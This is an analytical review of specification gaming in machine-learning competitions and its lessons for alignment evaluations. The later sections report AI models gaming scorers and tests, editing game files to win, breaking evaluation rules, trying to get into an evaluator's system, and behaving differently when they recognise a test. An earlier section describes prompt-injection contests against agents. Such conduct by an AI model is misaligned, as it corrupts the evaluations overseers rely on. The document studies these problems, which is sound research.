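They couldn't weaken the claims for the other two. One was a form of adversarial training, which trains a model on altered images that the developer keeps regenerating to fool it. It kept 47 percent accuracy on a set of small images. So adaptive attacks don't defeat every defence, and surviving a serious one is a meaningful test.

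Hidden gradients explain the runner-up's apparent strength better than the winner's. The winning denoiser has no random step, and its gradients are usable. They were hidden in the tournament only because attackers couldn't see the defences.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of hidden gradients. One is that attackers who know less do better. For example, the developers of one defence reported 80 percent accuracy against their own white-box attack, but images made to fool a different model lowered it to 67 percent. A white-box attacker can also use those images, so the developers' attack must have been weak. A better attack by Athalye and colleagues lowered accuracy to 30 percent.

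Other researchers then relied too heavily on the list. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a trend of using the five signs as a sufficient test, although some defences hide their gradients without showing these signs. LHCb's agreement test had the same weakness, since it caught careless entries but passing it proved little.

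### Did the tournament promise more?

Someone defending the tournament can reply that nobody promised security against an attacker with full knowledge of the defense. The rules set out a black-box contest, and the denoiser performed best in it. Kurakin and colleagues write that denoising fails when the attacker knows about it, and they describe a tournament as less conclusive than a proof. Liao and colleagues argue that black-box security matters more because white-box attacks are less likely in practice.

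This is a valid defence of the ranking. The denoiser did what the organisers asked, and there is no sign that the team exploited the scoring rule, so its win isn't specification gaming.

The reply is weaker as a defence of later claims about the method. Liao and colleagues claim in their abstract that the denoiser also makes a model more robust to white-box attacks, but concede in a footnote that the attackers in those tests didn't know about the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini answer that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful", because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. They argue that even a black-box attacker normally knows which method the defender uses and lacks only the exact parameters. The attackers in the tournament knew less than that until the team published its code.

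The evidence against the denoiser is still incomplete. Both re-tests were white-box, so neither measured how well the methods hold up against an attacker who knows the method but not the parameters. Athalye and Carlini say that in their experience, schemes that fail one kind of test tend to fail the other.

### Birds, bicycles and a single mistake

Ian Goodfellow, one of the tournament's organisers, and Nicholas Carlini, who took part in both re-tests, then helped to design a contest in which a defence would have to withstand any attacker. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest for classifiers that label a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers get the classifier's full code and trained model, and may submit any picture. One confident error breaks the defence. The first defence to go unbroken for 90 days wins half of the prize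 money.

In 2017, averaging protected defences from individual errors, and the winner mislabelled 33,956 images. The single-error rule removes that protection. Because the code is open, a defence can't depend on secrecy, and another rule excludes code that is deliberately hard to read. Allowing any picture stops defenders from preparing only for small pixel changes.

Without a pixel limit, however, the organisers no longer know the right answer in advance. An attacker could submit a picture of a bird riding a bicycle and call either answer wrong. At least three people must therefore label each picture, and the picture counts only if all of them are certain. Defenders can appeal if they find an accepted picture ambiguous. Before awarding the prize, a review board would check every picture the labellers had rejected, in case any was a valid attack.

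A classifier that always abstains never makes a mistake, so Brown and colleagues require correct answers on at least 80 percent of a private set of ordinary photographs. A classifier could still answer only the easiest 80 percent and abstain on everything unusual. The organisers accept this because they aim to prevent confident mistakes. A self-driving car with such a classifier would still need a safe way to act when the classifier abstains.

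A defence might satisfy the 90-day rule because few people tried to break it rather than because it is sound, and attackers could expect only small prizes.

*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) announced that prizes would come only after competitors had beaten a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Fixed attacks are easy to game. Brown and colleagues showed that a trivial defence, which adds a little noise and rounds the output, completely stopped two of the three.

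In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted an entry that scored 100 percent on every warm-up test. The contest's GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, says the organisers are verifying the entry and preparing to launch the full contest, but it records no launch or award. Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a listing of the project's code, dates the last change to September 2020. So the organisers probably never awarded the prize, and the rules meant to fix the tournament's problems remain untested.

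### Who decides that an attack on a language model worked

In recent red-teaming competitions, participants try to make language models break their rules. They can see how a model responds and adjust, so these contests come closer to adaptive attacks than the 2017 tournament did. But success is harder to judge because there is often no label to compare the answer with.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest run by the company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Contestants attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, with over 62,000 recorded successes. Automated judges ruled first, and human experts could decide appeals that needed detailed review.

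*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which attackers hid instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. To succeed, an attack usually had to pass both a program's check that the agent had carried out the harmful action and a language model's assessment of the agent's final reply. The model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack from the user, with a pass mark of 7. The organisers based the pass mark on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

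Neither account of the judging gives an error rate, and even a small one could noticeably inflate the number of successes. Participants requested a verdict on 67,634 attacks, and the judges passed 8,648. If the judges had wrongly passed 2 percent of the failures, about 1,200 of the recorded successes, or 14 percent, would be false. The effect would be largest for the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, against which 0.5 percent of all attempts were recorded as successful. Participants requested a verdict on about a quarter of their attempts, so a 2 percent error rate could account for all of the recorded successes against that model.

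The problem is probably smaller than this. In 32 of the 41 scenarios an attack had to pass both checks, so if the language model made a mistake, the harmful action would usually still have happened, but the user could have noticed something. Only two scenarios relied on the language model alone.

Judging errors can also be systematic. The 2025 contest offered $171,800 in prizes, awarded partly for the number of successful attacks, so anyone who found a kind of answer that the judge wrongly accepted had a reason to produce more like it.

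Appeals don't correct this kind of error well, because a participant has a reason to challenge a wrong rejection but not a wrong acceptance. Brown and colleagues gave defenders a right of appeal too. The 2025 paper mentions the appeals but doesn't report how many verdicts they reversed, so their effect on the results is unclear.

To build a benchmark from the contest, the organisers filtered the accepted attacks with a stricter automated judge and took up to five for each combination of 44 scenarios and 22 models. They ended up with 4,700 of a possible 4,840, so nearly every combination still had an attack that passed the stricter judge. Errors by the first judge may have distorted the success rates and the ranking, but they can't explain the finding that participants got every model to break its rules in almost every scenario. The stricter judge was also a language model, so the two may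 share some mistakes.

The success rates still depend on who attacked. The organisers of the 2025 contest warn that OpenAI's o3 may look worse than it is because it was added late, presumably when participants had become more skilled. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, since participants knew more about each scenario than a real attacker usually would. But a more skilled attacker with the same knowledge could succeed more often. The 464 participants kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate per attempt until the end, so they had not run out of attacks that worked.

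## What organisers changed and whether it worked

Several of the repairs described so far each target one known flaw. CARLA replaced its penalty formula, LHCb set guard tests and offered a Physics Prize, and the bird-or-bicycle contest limited how often a classifier could abstain. Organisers can also adopt general remedies before anyone has found a flaw. They can hide the test, inspect and retrain the entries, change the prizes, ask people to judge, or try the winning entries on a real machine.

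### Hidden tests and limited submissions

A hidden test set keeps competitors from looking up the answers, but each score can still reveal a little about those answers. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) gives an example with four test cases. A competitor submits 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 as the probabilities that the cases are positive, and receives an AUC of 0.75. Of the 14 ways to label the cases with both positives and negatives, only one gives this score, with the first and third cases positive and the others negative. The competitor can then submit the correct labels without improving the model.

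On larger test sets, a competitor can sometimes deduce some of the labels. Suppose a test has 45 negative and 55 positive cases, and an entry scores 0.985. Of the 45 × 55 = 2,475 pairs of a negative and a positive case, about 37 must then be ranked in the wrong order. If any of the seven lowest-ranked cases were positive, more than 37 negatives would rank above it, so all seven must be negative. The same argument shows that the 17 highest-ranked cases are positive. The competitor needs an excellent model and the exact numbers of positives and negatives to do this, but can then use the 24 deduced labels as extra training data.

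Whitehill also tested a more general attack, which considers every set of labels that fits the reported score. On 16 cases it improved the guesses slightly on average. But the number of possible sets of labels grows from 65,536 for 16 cases to about 10³⁰ for 100, so this brute-force method is impractical on a test of ordinary size. Both attacks are proofs of concept. Whitehill notes that competitors had already used a cruder method in practice, getting round a daily submission limit and tuning their models on the test set.

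Kaggle protects its final rankings by randomly splitting the test set into public and private subsets. Competitors see their scores on the public subset during the contest, and the private subset determines the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) used this split to measure how much teams overfit by testing repeatedly. If teams had fitted their models to the public subset, their scores should have dropped on the private one.

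Roelofs and colleagues found that public and private scores mostly agreed across 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 contests ranked by accuracy, the average gap was usually within two percentage points and went in either direction about equally often. Five contests had larger gaps. One had not split its data properly, and the other four had very small test sets, including one with 90 public cases and one with recordings from seven people. Overfitting was somewhat greater among the top tenth of submissions, but usually about one point or less.

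Chance affects scores less on larger test sets. If a model is right 80 percent of the time, chance typically moves its score by about 4 points on 90 cases, but by only 0.4 points on 10,000. If a team submits 20 such models with independent errors and keeps the best, luck would add about 8 points to its score on the small test and 0.7 on the large one. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum.

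They also question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable. They can't tell from their data, because Kaggle limited daily submissions, which may be one reason they found so little overfitting. Setting a limit takes an organiser almost no effort, but it also slows down honest teams.

The study could not have detected specification gaming, because Kaggle's private test cases come from the same source as the public ones and are scored by the same formula. An entry that exploits the source or the formula will do equally well on both sets, just as cars that stayed parked did on CARLA's secret routes. Only a hidden test set built differently from the public one, like Facebook's deepfake test, can expose such an entry.

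### Reading the code and training it again

The MineRL contests used much stricter checks. Entrants had to train a program to find a diamond in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. The program earned 1 point for its first log, more for each tool on the way, and 1,024 for the diamond. The organisers wanted general learning methods that need little practice, but a program could also score well by following hand-written Minecraft instructions.

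*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes the competition's first edition. A committee read the code of each team's best entry, and 13 teams went on to a second round. These teams submitted training code instead of finished agents, and the organisers trained each agent from scratch on fixed hardware, with at most 8 million frames of play (about 110 hours). The organisers also changed the game's textures and the effects of actions, and deleted any file over 4 megabytes in case it contained a model trained elsewhere.

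Retraining blocks entries that depend on extra computing power, extra practice or a smuggled-in model, but it is slow. Each team could submit five training procedures, and each ran for six days, so the organisers had committed to up to 390 machine-days in total. They could not speed up a single run with better hardware without breaking the rules, and the results came late. The committee also spent more hours than it had expected checking for hand-written behaviour, and competitors asked many questions about what the rule against it allowed.

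For the 2020 competition, the organisers tried to make hand-coding impossible by encoding the agent's actions and inventory as lists of 64 numbers with no readable meaning (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021, *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*). Competitors could no longer write rules such as "if you have wood, make planks". Teams responded by grouping human players' actions into clusters and letting their agents choose among those. Guss and colleagues report that the encoding completely stopped the earlier kinds of hand-engineering, and describe the resulting entries as reproducible and not specific to the game.

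*MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) lists a winner with 72.51 points, almost twice the runner-up's 39.55. The organisers had trained that agent themselves, in a changed environment. Yet according to a footnote, they later disqualified the original winner for breaking the rules. They don't name the rule. The entry's score had risen from 6.40 in the first round, which might have been a reason to re-examine it, but the team had also switched to a track that allowed more training methods.

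Retraining confirms that the submitted code produces the score within the permitted time and amount of practice, but someone still has to judge whether the code itself is allowed. In this case, the organisers caught the violation only after they had published the result.

In 2021 they added a track with almost no restrictions, where teams could write as many instructions as they liked. Three teams did well in that track and also reached the final of the restricted one:

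| Team | Unrestricted track | Restricted track, final round |
|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 22.97 |
| X3 | 442.38 | 76.97 |
| zhongguodui | 349.97 | 8.84 |

The gap between the tracks shows how much the restricted track's rules limited performance. In the open track, WinOrGoHome's agent found 21 diamonds in 100 attempts, using actions and rewards that the team had designed for Minecraft. It also trained on 2.5 billion frames, about 300 times the restricted track's limit, so hand-engineering doesn't explain the whole difference. The open track let teams use such methods without breaking the rules, but it is unknown whether this reduced rule-breaking in the restricted track.

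Qiu and colleagues argue that benchmark hacking persists because reviewing hundreds or thousands of scripts by hand costs too much. Their model distinguishes creative from mechanical effort, but the organiser sees only the final performance, so a competitor can replace ideas with brute-force tuning and still win the prize. They assume the high cost of review rather than deriving it from the model.

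MineRL's experience partly supports committee review. Review took a lot of work, but the committee needed to read only one entry per team, out of more than 540 submissions in the first round of 2019. This is enough to protect the prizes, but not to remove every rule-breaking entry from the leaderboard. A larger difficulty is that reviewers can enforce only existing rules, and most contests permit the tuning that Qiu and colleagues call hacking.

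Reviewing entries may also be getting easier. To test their model, Qiu and colleagues classified the techniques in their Kaggle scripts with written prompts, presumably given to a language model. An organiser could screen entries this way, although competitors who knew about the screening could write their code to suit the classifier.

### Why a single prize rewards exaggeration

Prizes can distort entries even when the scoring rule has no flaw. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, study contests in which people report the probability of an event. The usual scores for such reports are "proper", which means that a forecaster who wants the highest expected score should report exactly what they believe. One example is

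score = 1 − (y − x)²,

where y is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose two forecasters compete for one prize. Anna believes a team will win its match with probability 0.8, and knows that Ben will report 0.9. If she reports 0.8, she beats Ben only if the team loses, which she thinks has a probability of 0.2. If she reports 0.95, she beats him if the team wins. Her expected score falls from 0.84 to about 0.82, but her chance of the prize rises from 20 to 80 percent.

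This also happens in real contests. Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's annual contest to predict the results of a college basketball tournament in 2017. In an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, he said he modelled both the games and what competitors would submit, then searched for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". The interview shows what he intended, but not how far his submission departed from his real estimates or whether submitting those estimates would also have won.

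Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed, non-random way of choosing the winner can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. There are infinitely many probabilities to report but only a limited number of possible outcomes for the contest, so some changes to a report make no difference to who wins. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With two forecasters, a suitable rule is

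chance of winning = ½ + ½ · (own score − other's score).

Anna can't influence Ben's score, so she maximises her chance by maximising her own expected score:

| Anna's report | Expected score | Chance if the best score wins | Chance in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (honest) | 0.840 | 20% | 50.5% |
| 0.95 (exaggerated) | 0.818 | 80% | 49.4% |

Honest reporting now improves a forecaster's chance of winning, but only slightly, and the winner is chosen almost at random. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches certainty. This version guarantees honest reports only if learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. That condition may not hold in a tournament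 where the same teams play repeatedly. The support for both schemes is mathematical, and sponsors may be reluctant to deny the best entrant the prize because of a random draw.

Qiu and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite. In their model, weighting prizes more heavily towards the top ranks gives able competitors more reason to invest in ideas, which reduces the share of competitors who replace creative work with tuning. The two results are compatible because competitors make different choices in the two models. In Qiu and colleagues' model, they choose how hard to work and on what, but not how much risk to take. In Witkowski and colleagues' model, each forecaster's knowledge is fixed and they choose what to report. A real team can make both kinds of choice, so a large first prize may encourage better models and also riskier final submissions. Neither paper measures which effect is stronger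 in practice.

### Judges instead of a formula

The MineRL BASALT contests removed the scoring formula. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, give specification gaming as a reason. They wanted to encourage methods that use demonstrations, comparisons and other feedback to learn what people want, so they chose four Minecraft tasks that are hard to express as a reward. The tasks were to find a cave, to build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, to fence in a pair of animals beside a village house, and to build a new house in the style of the village.

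Judges read the same task description as the competitors, watched videos of two agents and chose the one that had done better. The organisers used TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates skill from match results, to turn thousands of these choices into a score for each agent on each task. They then put the scores for the four tasks on a common scale and averaged them. They also read the leading teams' code and retrained those teams' agents with up to ten hours of human feedback, and found no discrepancy serious enough to disqualify anyone.

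This design makes some tricks pointless, because a judge would see that an agent had stayed in one place or ended a task early. The organisers could also allow almost any method, and Shah and colleagues received hardly any questions about the rules, unlike in the 2019 diamond contest.

The winner, a team called KAIROS, relied partly on hand-written instructions. It trained one network to navigate by imitating people and another to recognise scenes, using about 82,000 labelled images. Human designers wrote the rest, including a script that ended the cave task when the second network classified the agent as inside a cave with high confidence. The entry also won the prize for the most human-like behaviour. KAIROS won overall because of its score of 2.81 on the waterfall task, as it was about average on the other three tasks.

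*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) reports that scripts played an even larger part in 2022. The organisers supplied a model that OpenAI had trained to play Minecraft and asked teams to refine it with human feedback. The winning team, GoUp, used that model to move around and trained detectors for caves, animals and flat ground. It built houses with hard-coded sequences for pillars, walls and doors.

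| Entry, 2022 | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two human players | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Organisers' baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| Random actions | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

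Whether the scripts count as gaming depends on which of the contest's aims one judges them by. They did build houses, and the judges could see the results, so they were fair solutions to the four tasks. Shah and colleagues had said that any method of solving the tasks would count as progress. But the contest was also meant to advance learning from human feedback, and a script for stacking Minecraft walls does not do that. The judges saw only videos, so they could not reward a team for how its agent had learned. Learning from feedback was therefore neglected, like efficiency in the power-grid contest.

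Milani and colleagues explain that banning methods, as the diamond contests did, would have meant more checking and more arguments over the rules. They allowed all methods and offered separate research prizes instead, with each of five advisers giving $1,000 to one team. KAIROS received one of these in 2022 for a new learning method that followed the contest's intent closely, although its agent scored slightly below the organisers' baseline. The main prizes were $7,000, $4,000 and $3,000, so a team that cared about money still had good reason to write scripts.

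Human judgement was also noisy. In 2021 the top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, while the typical uncertainty in one agent's rating on one task was about 0.7 before rescaling. Shah and colleagues accept that a second round of judging might have changed the order of these teams. Judges answered "draw" about 80 percent of the time that year. In 2022, with judges recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing site, they did so between 28 and 44 percent of the time, depending on the task. Better agents may have been easier to tell apart, but the change of judges could also explain the drop.

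The organisers required the crowdsourced judges to have a strong record on the site and pass a test of Minecraft knowledge, and asked them to justify every choice. They still threw out 417 answers, about 12 percent of the total, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant explanations. Discarding these answers removes careless judging, but careful judges could still all make the same mistake. For example, an agent could build only the front of a house and film it from a flattering angle. The written task requires a tour that shows all the walls and the roof, which guards against this. Neither retrospective describes an entry that fooled the judges this way.

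Judging was also slow. Shah and colleagues finished it and announced the winners only about a week before the contest's workshop, and they advise future organisers to leave three months between the submission deadline and the workshop. The public leaderboard had too few comparisons to be reliable, and its order was completely different from the final one. This made it useless for probing, but also for honest teams that wanted to know whether a change had helped. TrueSkill scores depend on which agents take part, so nobody can use them to compare entries from different years.

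### From the simulator to a real table

Running entries on a real machine is the most direct check on whether they exploit a simulator, because the simulator's flaws are absent. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest that prepared for such a trial. Entrants programmed a robot arm to play air hockey, in which players use mallets to hit a puck across a table into the opponent's goal.

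Competitors developed their programs in an idealised simulator, but the organisers scored them in a modified one with noise, disturbances and moments when the system lost track of the puck. Teams could test in the modified simulator once a day. When the organisers later added these difficulties one at a time, disturbances to the puck and lost tracking reduced the entries' performance most.

The organisers also put safety ahead of playing performance. An entry received 3 penalty points if the mallet left its permitted area during a ten-second stretch of play, 2 if a joint exceeded its position limit, 1 if a joint moved too fast, and between 0.5 and 2 if the program took too long to respond. The total put each entry into one of three levels: deployable, improvable or non-deployable. Playing performance counted only within a level, so extra goals couldn't make up for dangerous movements.

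| Entry in the qualifying stage | Penalty points | Level | Playing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | 327.5 | Deployable | 73.8 |
| GXU-LIPE | 475.5 | Deployable | 37.1 |
| SpaceR | 221.0 | Deployable | 34.4 |
| Kalash Jain | 0.0 | Deployable | 9.5 |
| RL3_polimi | 920.0 | Improvable | 41.0 |

RL3_polimi had the third-best playing score but finished behind every deployable entry, including one that never scored a goal in the hitting task. CARLA's formula had let teams trade distance against collisions, but under this ranking a higher playing score could not make up for a lower deployability level.

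Within a level, safety no longer affected ranking. GXU-LIPE ranked above SpaceR despite having more than twice as many penalty points, because both were under the limit of 500. As with LHCb's guard tests, competitors had no reason to do better than the threshold. The threshold was also lenient. In a full 15-minute match, an entry could collect 45 points and still count as deployable, so its mallet could leave the permitted area in 15 of the 90 ten-second stretches. Several violations of the same kind within one stretch added no more points than a single violation.

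The organisers then put the top three entries on real robots. Signals took about 40 milliseconds longer than in the simulator. This delay could make a previously safe movement dangerous, so the organisers added another safety layer and adjusted the programs by hand. Every team played much worse than in simulation. The organisers left this stage out of the ranking because the entries had needed so much help.

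Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their modified simulator "closely predicts the results we can expect on real-world deployment". The evidence for this is thin. The simulated winner, which relied mostly on classical control methods, also did best on the real table, but the organisers recorded only two full games, among three teams whose programs they had helped to tune. The trial did show that the entries could play complete games on real hardware, and that entries rated "deployable" still needed the extra layer to run safely. Liu and colleagues plan to make the real-robot stage count in future editions.

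## What carries over to alignment evaluations

The organisers of the air-hockey contest could test the leading programs on a real table. People who run alignment evaluations rarely have that option, because the equivalent test would be to release the system. They depend on scores from artificial situations, so it matters whether those scores fail in the same ways as competition scores.

The argument that they do has four steps:

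1. Competitions choose entries by their scores.
2. Choosing by score finds gaps between the score and the aim behind it.
3. Scores on alignment evaluations influence how developers train models and which ones they release.
4. So someone, or the model itself, will find the gaps in alignment evaluations too.

### How far the argument holds

Competitions select entries by score, but they also give people an incentive to search for better scores. The stopping rule used in CARLA came from teams that studied the scoring formula and tried several stopping distances on the leaderboard. A process that only ranked existing entries would find fewer gaps between the score and the intended goal.

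Competitions don't expose every gap in their scoring rules, even when they offer prizes. The two best power-grid entries of 2021 showed no sign of the deliberate blackouts that the scoring rule sometimes rewarded. Exploiting that gap required an agent to forecast its own failure, whereas parking a car was easy. The cases therefore support the narrower claim that selecting entries by score exposes gaps that are easy to exploit and worth a lot of points.

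Alignment evaluations influence release decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and one of the four supports for this claim is Anthropic's own alignment assessment.

Developers can object that they don't train on these evaluations, so nothing pushes a model towards the gaps. But a developer who tests several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score is also selecting. Suppose that two versions behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test:

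| | Misbehaves in real use | Recognises a test | Misbehaves in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Version B | 20% | 70% | 6% |

The developer releases version B, which is twice as bad in use. Nobody trained it to pass the test.

This kind of selection is much weaker than training, though. Choosing one of eight (2³) versions uses at most three bits of information, and ten such choices use at most 30. Selection can favour a version that already exploits a gap, but it is unlikely to create an elaborate exploit from nothing. Its weakness lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, and the risk grows with the number of versions a developer tests.

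A developer also has more to lose than a competitor. A CARLA team suffers no harm if its car would crash on a real road, but a company that releases a harmful model bears some of the damage, so it has a reason to look for gaps in its own tests. Competitions alone don't justify the conclusion that someone "will" find the gaps. However, there is now direct evidence from language models, which may find them without any selection by people.

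### Models that exploit the score themselves

In most of the competitions, people found the exploit. But a language model can read a task, infer how the evaluator will score its output, and act on that within a single run.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one, the file describing an article to summarise is empty, and according to the prompt, a program will check only whether every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the scoring code and made up a summary. In a customer-service setting, the model is supposed to send each customer a link for rating it, and the test measures whether it withholds the link more often from angry customers. In a coding setting, one unit test passes only if the code gives a wrong output. A model games this setting if it submits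 code that passes every test instead of using the available command to withdraw.

Grok 4 gamed the tests most often. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 gamed them least often, but still did so in most settings.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The training raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. This weakens the objection that developers don't train on alignment evaluations, because ordinary training on other scored tasks made the models more likely to exploit a score. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some models were too weak before training to get far enough in the harder settings to game them. Most models in the study date from 2025, so the rates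 may not apply to current ones.

The wording of a prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, described a game of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) to three reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's r1. Every legal move in the given position loses. The description also listed the game's files and commands for editing them or leaving the game. The models gave one reply each time, and no program carried it out. The table shows how often they chose to edit a file or to leave:

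| Instruction to the model | o1 | o3-mini | r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: edits a file | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Win the game: edits a file | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Do anything to win: edits a file | 28% | 62% | 36% |
| Be an "evil" player: edits a file | 11% | 75% | 48% |
| Find a creative way to win: edits a file | 63% | 80% | 81% |
| Never consider a losing move: edits a file | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Never consider a losing move: leaves the game | 55% | 66% | 51% |

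Malmqvist gives an average of 77.3 percent for the "creative" instruction, but the three models' figures average 74.7 percent. The experiment recorded only the actions the models described and did not test what they would do with real files. Still, one sentence in the prompt can raise the measured rate from zero to about 80 percent, so whoever writes the prompt largely determines the result.

Under the last instruction, the model behaved much like CARLA's parked car. More than half of those runs ended with the model quitting, but a score that counted only edited files would show almost no gaming. Whether quitting is gaming depends on what the tester wanted. Here it follows the instruction literally, and in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' coding setting, withdrawing is the honest response to a faulty test.

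### Exploits found within an hour

More recent evidence comes from agents that resemble competitors more closely because they see a score and try to raise it. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research system in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents work on open problems for up to an hour at a time and a program scores their answers. The agents exploited weak scoring rules four times, usually in the first round after the weakness appeared.

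One task was to build the smallest neural network that adds ten-digit numbers, with the number of parameters as the score. In 2.5 minutes, the agents got the count down to one by rewriting four weights as constants in the program code, which the score didn't include. Under a stricter count, the network had five parameters.

In another task, agents looked for a quantum error-correcting code larger than any found before. The scoring rule gave partial credit to any candidate with a "residual" below 1. The residual measures how far a candidate is from being a valid code, and is zero for a valid one. A candidate of size 25 with a residual of 0.072 therefore outscored a confirmed code of size 24, even though the candidate wasn't a valid code. Ganesan now gives credit only for residuals below 0.01, which makes the loophole smaller but doesn't remove it.

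The other two incidents came from a search for planets that slightly dim their star as they pass in front of it. Agents reported dips in brightness of 500 to 1,200 percent, though a planet can't block more than 100 percent of a star's light. After Ganesan added physical limits, an agent exploited the lack of a cap on events seen only once or twice by submitting 279 of them.

Unlike the competition literature, Ganesan counts all the runs. Of 104 recorded runs, 39 beat the solution they started from. Three of these were outright gaming, and five were planet searches whose scoring rule turned out to be exploitable. So between 8 and 21 percent of the apparent improvements were suspect. This range comes from one operator, one model and a hand-picked set of problems, so it can't serve as a general rate.

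Ganesan credits two defences, hidden test data and deliberate attempts to break the scorer before using it. The hidden data can't have stopped the partial-credit exploit, because the same program computes both the public and hidden scores for problems with an exact checker. CARLA's secret routes had the same limitation.

Another fault involved no gaming. In a fully automated experiment, one agent wrote the scoring rule for a search for smaller sorting networks and reversed the ends of the scale. A network with 186 comparators scored 1.0 and the record of 180 scored 0.455. A record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364, and the system would have recorded it as a regression. Test cases, an audit by a second agent and an independent checker all missed the mistake because they tested whether the scorer recognised valid networks, not whether it ranked better ones higher.

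In two of the four gaming incidents, the agents described the exploit in their own notes, so Ganesan calls reading the notes an easy way to detect gaming. Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show that this method isn't reliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which models must follow set rules while breaking into a simulated network to find a hidden string. A language model reviewed the records and found that every model tested had tried to break the rules in some runs. When the testers asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore has people read the records before it publishes a capability result.

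One of those tests was impossible to solve because it contained an error. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. This is rule-breaking rather than specification gaming, and CARLA bans teams for it. Evaluators can't deter a model with a ban, so they have to rely on secure software. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and concludes that training methods matter a great deal. Better models may therefore cheat less, but they won't necessarily.

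### Tests that a model recognises

Competitors know they are in a competition, and organisers can plan for that, whereas a model has to infer that it is in a test. Recent models often consider the possibility. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, a 2026 report on AISI's findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, states that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as usual. To look for an effect on behaviour, Anthropic has an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state review records of automated audits, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how clearly awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's records scored 6 or higher, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that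 Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A model that behaved better because it recognised the test would get the same score as one that took less care for the same reason.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent when the prompt included an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57 to 53 percent.

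The 34 percent may itself underestimate how often the model cheats outside tests, because the model may sometimes suspect a test even without the extra line. If it did so in half of the runs and cheated in 7 percent of those, it would have to cheat in 61 percent of the rest to reach 34 percent overall, since (7 + 61) / 2 = 34. The results come from one task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

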